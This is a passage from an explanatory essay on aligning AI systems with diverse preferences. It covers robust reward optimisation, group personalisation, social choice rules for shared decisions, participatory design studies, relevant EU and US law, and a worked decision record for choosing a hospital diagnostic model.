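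Suppose two answers have learned rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and $\delta = 0.5$. Ordinary training without a KL penalty always gives the first. Standard DRO gives each answer half the time, despite the evidence that the first is better. Minimax regret gives the first answer 70% of the time. If the second answer's true reward is 1.3, this policy earns 1.09 and its regret is 0.21. If the first answer's true reward is 1.5, the regret is also 0.21. With an even split, the regret could reach 0.35.

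The experiments support this choice. Wang and colleagues scored the trained models with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences. The highest gold reward during training was 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 and 1.20 with two standard algorithms, and 0.79 with standard DRO. Since none of the methods trained on the gold reward, this is a fairer test than comparing each method on its own objective.

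However, the true reward here is the average over all users. An answer that everyone rates 0.5 counts the same as one that half rate 0 and half rate 1, so the method does nothing for people whose preferences differ from the average. More comparisons would make the reward model more accurate and justify a smaller $\delta$, but people who like detail would still disagree with people who like brevity. In the earlier terms, error in the reward model calls for an evidence set, and disagreement among users may call for a claims set.

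Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, use one uncertainty set for both problems. They let the probability that people choose one answer over another vary within a KL radius $\rho$ of its estimate, and say the radius can reflect noise, disagreement between raters or later changes in preferences. The resulting model beat a non-robust version in five of six summarisation tests judged by language models.

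A single radius is awkward because the two problems differ so much in size. In the example with short and detailed answers, the pooled data suggest that 74% choose the short one. With 1,000 comparisons, a radius of about 0.002 covers the 95% margin of sampling error. The radius would have to be about 0.92, more than 400 times as large, to include the minority's own 10% probability of choosing the short answer. If a designer sets the radius by the amount of data, the minority falls outside the set. A radius large enough to include the minority also admits many preferences that nobody holds, and the designer has to guard against those too.

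### Giving different people different answers

A language model, unlike a single decision line, can give different people different answers. With information about which users liked detail, it could give everybody their favourite answer without a trade-off. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the term "option-value loss" for the benefit lost by fixing one set of preference weights in training. A system that kept a full menu of answers could choose the best one once the user's preference was known. The same paper finds that RLHF is beneficial when the objective is stable and the reward matches it, so the case for waiting to choose depends on how much users' aims vary.

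In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop GLHF, a method for personalising by group that allows groups to overlap. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could require over a million models. GLHF instead keeps one mix of answers per group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. Each comparison a user makes updates all of their groups.

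With enough data, the distortion limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population also holds for every named group, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group. The guarantee therefore covers groups that are already doing fairly well, as well as the worst-off group. Adding groups requires little extra data, but the error for each group still depends on how many of its members are in the sample. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, distortion approaches 1. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, personalising can't improve on the worst-case limit.

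Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison for each person who had rated four coffees in a public tasting, and used other tasters' ratings to measure satisfaction. Their second test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing 16 kinds of reader.

| Average distortion for the worst-served group | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
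| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All options equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, learning from pooled choices raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group less satisfied than serving the coffees at random would have. Using groups produced convincing gains in this test, but the researchers had chosen the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings. A developer who picked less informative groups would gain less.

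Personalisation also needs information about users. Some people won't disclose it, and a wrong guess can give them an answer meant for somebody else. An answer can also affect people other than the user. Someone who wants help writing a false rumour may be fully satisfied with a model that helps, but the interests of the rumour's target also matter, and that person never took part in the comparison.

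### Decisions that people have to share

Some decisions can't differ from person to person. If a model recommends who should receive a donated kidney, the same recommendation applies to everyone with a view on the matter. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such cases by examining the effects of a model's decisions on people instead of the model's parameters.

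They describe each option by a list of features and assume that each participant's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's impact $\psi$ is the average amount of each feature it delivers, compared with choosing by coin toss. If $\theta_n$ lists participant $n$'s weights, that participant's welfare is

$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

The main theorem is that the achievable impacts form a convex set, with flat sides if the number of decisions is finite, and that each impact inside the set corresponds to one setting of the model, apart from changes that don't affect its decisions. A planner can therefore choose an outcome directly, then work back to the model that produces it.

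Suppose a charity's model decides which food banks get donations. Half its decisions are between a nearby food bank and a remote one, and half are between a poorer area and a richer one. Each impact can range from $-\tfrac12$ (always remote, always richer) to $\tfrac12$ (always nearby, always poorer). Ana's weights are 3 for nearness and 1 for poverty, and Ben's are $-1$ and 2. Both want donations to go to poorer areas, so every sensible rule sets that impact to $\tfrac12$. They disagree about nearness:

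| Rule | Impact on nearness | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Highest total with at least 0.75 each | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Highest minimum | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.75 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a family of rules, including the middle one, that maximise total welfare subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups. Raising the floor as high as possible gives the max-min rule. The planner can see how much each step reduces total welfare, here by 0.50 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

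These totals assume that one unit of Ana's welfare equals one unit of Ben's. If the weights come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices, someone who chooses less consistently gets smaller weights and so has less influence on the total. Ben might count for less because he cares less, or because he was tired when he filled in the survey.

Participants can also exploit the rules. If Ben claims that his weight on nearness is $-10$, the highest-total rule always favours remote food banks. His true welfare then rises from 0.50 to 1.50, and Ana's falls from 2.00 to $-1.00$. Exaggerating can also benefit a participant under the max-min rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying under a random dictatorship, which draws one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. A single model can reproduce its average impact. For the charity, this model would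 always favour poorer areas and choose between nearby and remote food banks with equal probability, which gives Ana 0.50 and Ben 1.00. Their total of 1.50 is 1.00 less than the highest-total rule would achieve if both told the truth.

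## Who should choose the uncertainty set?

The charity's planner could choose between rules only because somebody had already given the planner that job. Somebody also has to choose the uncertainty set for a hospital's model, and there are four obvious candidates:

| Who chooses | What they know best | Who can hold them to account | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model fails, and which alternatives were possible | Customers, mostly through contracts | Gains from a high average score and cheap training |
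| Operator, such as a hospital | Its patients, and what happens after an error | Patients, funders and courts | Pays for follow-up tests and compensation |
| People affected | What an error costs them | Hardly anyone | Gain from extra weight on their own group |
| Legislator or regulator | Effects across many systems | Voters and courts | Depends on majorities and hears most from organised lobbies |

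*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) treats part of this conflict as an economic problem. The policymaker wants to maximise social welfare, the designer has a private objective, and the two may have different information. A regulator who sees only the finished model may not know whether the designer could have chosen one that worked better for older patients.

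Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that when AI shapes access to things like welfare or credit, private goals alone can't justify using it, and people need a rationale they could accept despite their moral differences. This limits the reasons anyone can give for their choice of uncertainty set. Gabriel infers that developers and operators have a duty to test such systems and explain their performance in non-technical terms. On this view, a public hospital couldn't defend a 40% error rate for older patients by saying the model was cheaper. But two hospitals could give acceptable public reasons for different models, so someone still has to choose.

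### Letting a doctor set the level of caution

Singh and colleagues want to move the choice from the developer to the operator. In their example, an engineer trains a model on records from hospitals across Europe, for medical software that doctors may use inside or outside Europe. With most methods, the engineer has to guess how cautious those doctors will want to be. Singh and colleagues instead train one model for a range of caution levels, and each doctor picks a level when using it.

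The level $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. The objective $\rho_\lambda$ is CVaR over the worst-served fraction $1-\lambda$ of hospitals, so it is the average loss over all hospitals at $\lambda = 0$ and the loss at the worst-served hospital at $\lambda = 1$. The model takes $\lambda$ as an extra input, so its prediction for a patient with features $x$ is $h(x, \lambda)$.

Their algorithm, imprecise risk optimisation, repeats four steps:

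1. Draw several levels, and calculate each hospital's loss with the model set to each level.
2. For each level, find the gradient of $\rho_\lambda$.
3. Find the distribution $Q$ over levels that makes the average gradient as short as possible: $\min_Q \big\| \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim Q}[\nabla \rho_\lambda] \big\|$.
4. Change the model's parameters by a small step in the opposite direction.

If the shortest average gradient isn't zero, a small enough step improves the objective at every level. If it is zero, no small change can help at every level, for the same reason that a weighted average of the groups' gradients is zero at a DRO solution. The engineer therefore doesn't have to decide which levels matter most. In practice, the algorithm searches only one family of distributions and estimates the gradients from samples, so the improvement is approximate. Singh and colleagues also prove an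 error bound, but it assumes the objective is linear in the hospitals' losses. CVaR isn't, so the experiments are the main evidence.

One experiment used coloured handwritten digits. In seven of the ten training domains, red indicated the negative class at least 86% of the time. The table shows accuracy in three test domains:

| | Red always negative | Colour uninformative | Red always positive |
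|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Adjustable model | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The adjustable model's scores use level 0 in the first column and a level close to 1 in the other two. ERM and group DRO had no setting to change. The table therefore shows what an operator can achieve by correctly guessing which kind of domain is coming. It doesn't show what happens after a wrong guess.

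Another experiment predicts bicycle rentals and is a fairer test because it compares the models across all levels. The adjustable model's largest regret was 0.42, compared with 0.66 for a model trained only for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained only for the average. An adjustable model trained with equal weight on every level had a largest regret of 0.72, so searching for the best $Q$ seems to help.

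The doctor can adjust the model only within limits the developer set. When Singh and colleagues trained on just two domains with similar colour patterns, the adjustable model was right 28.4% of the time in a domain with the opposite pattern, about the same as ERM. Its accuracy rose to 71.4% when they added a penalty for unequal losses across domains, but the doctor can't add that penalty after training.

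The levels also leave out some moral positions. In the earlier example of three hospitals with 9,000, 900 and 100 patients, CVaR over hospitals selects model B up to a level of about 0.42 and model C above that. Model A makes the fewest errors in total, but no level selects it because even level 0 gives each hospital equal weight. A doctor who thinks every patient should count equally therefore has no setting that matches that view. Singh and colleagues considered letting operators set each domain's weight directly, but decided against it because the weights are hard to interpret and operators might favour domains that are easy to predict.

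### May a doctor choose for patients?

A doctor is often better placed than an engineer to predict which patients will come. Singh and colleagues suggest a low level of caution if new cases will resemble most of the training data and a high one if they may not. Doctors can help with that judgement about evidence, but they have no similar expertise in how many errors younger patients should accept to help older ones. Singh and colleagues also concede that operators may struggle to say how cautious they are, and that it is unclear how to match a level to a particular hospital.

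Setting a single level for a whole clinic also raises a problem of consent, because it moves risk from some patients to others. Patients can accept a risk for themselves, often with a doctor's help, but nobody can consent to that shift on another patient's behalf.

This problem disappears if the doctor can set the level separately for each patient. In the clinic with 900 younger and 100 older patients, model A had error rates of 5% and 40%, B had 15% and 30%, and C had 28% for both. If an adjustable model could reproduce all three, the doctor could use A's setting for younger patients and C's for older ones. The clinic would then make $45 + 28 = 73$ errors, fewer than with any single setting, and each group would get its best available result. The doctor would be choosing for one patient at a time, as doctors normally do. This works only if the doctor knows which group the patient belongs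 to and may use that information.

### Reading the weights off a finished system

Outsiders can sometimes work out whose interests a system favours even if nobody has explained the choice. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that common fairness tests take the owner's objective as given. An employer who hired only for profit and predicted productivity perfectly would pass such a test, however much inequality resulted. They also ask who gets to pick the objective, and propose implied welfare weights as one measure of people's power over a system.

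Suppose a treatment costs $c$ and improves the outcome of people with features $x$ by $\Delta(x)$ on average. If the system maximises weighted benefits minus costs, it treats these people only when the weight $\omega(x)$ on their outcomes is high enough:

$$\omega(x) \ge \frac{c}{\Delta(x)}$$

Suppose a follow-up visit costs €100 and prevents half a day of illness for patients in one district and two days for patients in another. A hospital that offers visits only in the first district is acting as if preventing a day of illness is worth at least €200 there and at most €50 in the second.

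The clinic's choice of model also implies weights on different patients' errors. As the discussion of Harsanyi's rule showed, C is the best choice only if an error for an older patient counts at least 58.5 times as much as one for a younger patient. Few people who choose group DRO are likely to have that number in mind.

Kasy and Abebe use the COMPAS data on defendants to show that predictions can become fairer by one measure while inequality grows. They compare scores adjusted in favour of Black defendants, the original scores, and perfect predictions. Among defendants classed as medium or high risk, the racial gap in reoffending was 12 points with the adjusted scores, 4 with the original ones and zero with perfect predictions, so fairness improved at each step by this measure. But the estimated racial gap in average jail time was 12 days with the adjusted scores and about 23 with the other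 two. These estimates assume that the recorded features account for everything that affects both the scores and jail time, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

Giving a group priority doesn't prove that its members have a higher weight, because they may benefit more. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) separate the two explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. They estimated how much different households gained in consumption, child health and school attendance, then looked for the weights that best explained the programme's ranking of households. Indigenous households were more likely to get the programme, but they also benefited much more from it. The ranking therefore didn't imply a higher weight on them, and was consistent with a lower one. It did imply extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households, which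 broadly matched the preferences Mexican residents reported in a 2023 survey.

Implied weights are a good way to start an argument about a system, but they don't show what anybody intended. If the clinic never had the option of model B, we can't infer from its use of A how it would have compared the two models. An auditor also needs to know how much harm each error does, which is harder to measure than the error rate.

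### Who controls the objective?

Kasy develops the argument about power in *The Means of Prediction* (2025). According to Autor's (2026) review, the book's main claim is that conflicts over AI are between people with different interests, and that those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy decide whose interests prevail. Facebook's algorithms, for example, maximise engagement and profit as intended, so Kasy doesn't regard the resulting harm to others as an engineering mistake.

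Kasy thinks individual control over data can't solve this problem because models learn patterns across people. If one older patient withholds their records, the hospital can still predict that patient's health from other people's records. Kasy therefore wants collective control, and suggests either panels of randomly selected citizens or a system in which people vote on each question themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust.

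Kasy also argues that what matters is the objective, the data and the available choices, and that the public doesn't need to understand the algorithms because most of them give roughly the same predictions for a given problem. That is broadly right for an uncertainty set, since patients can judge a table of error rates without knowing how to calculate a gradient. But technical details can change who benefits. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO made little difference to some models until the researchers added strong regularisation. Tao (2026) similarly suggests in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* that Kasy's book may understate technical issues such as explainability.

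Autor notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to corporate power in general. This may not matter much for a hospital model, because patients have a reason to want a say in either case.

### What happens when people take part?

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most detailed attempts to give affected people that say. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. A new algorithm would have to balance recipients' needs against volunteers' driving distances.

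The researchers recruited 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant, from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Participants first said which facts the algorithm should consider. They then compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned a model of each person's choices. They could also write their own scoring rules. Each participant looked at example decisions from the learned model and from their own rules, and picked whichever better represented their views.

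For each donation, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With $m$ recipients, the first in each ranking gets $m-1$ points, the second gets $m-2$, and so on down to zero. The charity's staff see the recommended recipients with each one's score and average rank among each type of participant. In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without increasing driving distances. Participants also said they trusted it and considered it fair.

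These results are encouraging, but the participants controlled only part of the system. They decided how to weigh the facts about each recipient, while the charity decided to introduce an algorithm and its staff could still overrule the recommendations. Kasy criticises participatory design for often giving people a "mere consulting role", but WeBuildAI gave participants more power than that.

Other researchers ask people to choose between models instead of between individual cases. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced a method that infers from these choices how someone weighs different errors. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried it with ten people, who compared pairs of cancer classifiers. They were shown how many of 100 patients each classifier would diagnose correctly, miss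 or wrongly flag.

The method assumes that a person wants to maximise

$$a \times \text{true negatives} + (1-a) \times \text{true positives}$$

The best classifier for that person flags a patient whenever the predicted chance of cancer is at least $a$, so a binary search over thresholds can estimate $a$ from a few comparisons. The estimates ranged from 0.031 to 0.359, which means that one person considered a missed cancer about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, while another considered it only 1.8 times as bad.

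The estimated values correctly predicted at least 87% of further choices for nine participants and 73% for the tenth. Ali and colleagues didn't compare the method with a simpler one, so it is hard to say how good this accuracy is. But none of the participants could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, which suggests that comparing results is easier than stating a weight. The study didn't cover how errors should be divided between groups.

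### Who gets asked, and how stable are the answers?

WeBuildAI did not include the people who eat the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who generally knew nothing about how donations reached them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers, and only 15 completed all the individual sessions. The ten people in Ali and colleagues' study were all graduates aged 25 to 28. Neither group is a good guide to what older patients would want.

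The number of people invited from each group can also determine the outcome. Suppose the clinic's patients rank models A, B and C by their own risk of error. Younger patients rank them A, B, C, and older patients rank them C, B, A. If all 1,000 patients vote by the Borda rule, A gets 1,800 points, B gets 1,000 and C gets 200. If the clinic invites ten patients from each group, all three models tie. Choosing the panel is much like choosing group weights. The Borda rule also ignores how much each voter gains or loses, so when C is compared with B, a 2-point reduction in an older patient's risk counts the same as a 13-point increase in a younger patient's risk.

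People may not give the same answer twice. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated the questions over ten sessions. The answers were unstable enough that the researchers warned that a model of someone's stated preferences may not match their moral values. Repeating questions can reveal instability but doesn't show which answer to use.

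A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to collect. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that methods based on individual preferences can hold back social and distributive justice. Parents can rank the schools on offer, but a ranking doesn't let them ask for better schools. Similarly, older patients at the clinic might reject all three models and ask for the blood test that doctors rarely order for them, so a panel needs the power to give that answer.

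Surveys reach more people, but they may reveal disagreement instead of a mandate. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read about an algorithm that ignored demographic groups, favoured historically marginalised ones or favoured historically privileged ones. People across the political spectrum approved of algorithms that ignored groups and condemned those that favoured privileged ones.

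Participants disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated this as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, the split was between racial minorities, who approved, and the dominant racial group, who didn't. Telling participants that the system was unjust made no difference. Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

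The survey suggests that naming the groups will be controversial even among people who all say they want fair algorithms. It doesn't establish what people think of group DRO, which can use group labels in training without favouring anyone when the trained model makes a decision.

### What the law allows

The law restricts how organisations use data about groups, but it generally doesn't say how many errors one group should accept for another's benefit.

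Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. It also lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it after correcting the bias, and show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. This permission didn't cover hospitals that only operate a model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to operators and to other kinds of AI. The resulting Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026, so a hospital should check the amended wording before relying on the permission. EU law doesn't include age or sex in its special categories of data, so it is easier to compare older and younger patients than ethnic groups.

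Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The text doesn't mention training weights, so it is arguable whether the ban covers a hiring model that uses group labels only in training. In healthcare, a 2024 federal rule required providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

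In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which means neutral practices with unequal results. His executive order couldn't repeal the disparate-impact provision that Congress had written into Title VII. In June, the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that employees from a majority group don't need stronger evidence of discrimination than anyone else. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules from its regulations for recipients of federal funds. These changes reduced federal pressure on organisations to look for unequal error rates, and made it easier in some courts for majority employees to challenge measures that favour a minority.

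### A decision record for a hospital model

None of the four candidates is well placed to make the whole choice. In a sensible division, the law would set limits, the developer would supply several models with their error rates, patients would help choose the groups and acceptable losses, and the hospital would take responsibility for the result. A short public record can show who decided what.

Suppose a European hospital can choose between models with the same error rates as A, B and C, but the groups are now an ethnic majority and an ethnic minority that makes up 10% of patients. The hospital knows ethnicity only for volunteers in a research sample, so it can't use a different model for each group. Its record might look like this:

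| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Groups | Ethnic majority and minority. The hospital will monitor smaller groups once it has enough records. |
| Expected patient mix | 8% to 12% minority |
| Uncertainty set | Every mix with 5% to 55% minority patients |
| Baseline constants | Zero for both groups, because the hospital attributes the gap to tests it failed to order |
| Model chosen | B |
| Accepted losses | Per 1,000 patients, 90 more errors in the majority and 10 fewer in the minority than with A |
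| Approval | The developer signs the error rates, a panel with patients from both groups recommends a model, and the hospital board decides |
| Review | After one year, or as soon as the minority's error rate exceeds 35% |

If the set covered only the expected patient mix, with a minority share of 8% to 12%, A would win, with a worst average error rate of 9.2% compared with 16.8% for B. The other mixes are included to protect the minority. At the upper limit of a 55% minority share, an error for a minority patient counts 11 times as much as one for a majority patient. B overtakes A when this ratio passes nine, so B wins. If the limit were 45%, A would win.

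The baseline constants matter just as much. If the hospital set them at the lowest error rate that any of the three models achieves for each group, 5% and 28%, the worst-case result would be 6.6 points above the constants for A and 9.6 for B, so the hospital would choose A. The hospital's reason for using zero is that the hospital itself caused the gap, so the board should have evidence that it did. If the board can't defend nine extra errors for each one prevented, it should choose A and spend its effort on ordering the missing tests.

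The record should also include the number of patients behind each figure. An error rate of 30% measured on 100 minority patients has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the 2-point difference between B and C could easily be due to chance.

To contest the decision, patients should be able to ask for the error rate of a group the hospital hasn't named, and the hospital should either calculate it or say how many more records it needs. They should also be able to challenge any entry before someone who took no part in the approval. Publishing the points at which the choice changes would help both sides. A majority patient who thinks the 55% limit is too high could see that lowering it below 50% would change the model, and a minority patient who wants C could see that the limit would have to rise to about 87%. If a challenge succeeds, the hospital should choose again with the corrected entry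 and offer a doctor's review to patients whose diagnoses may have been affected.
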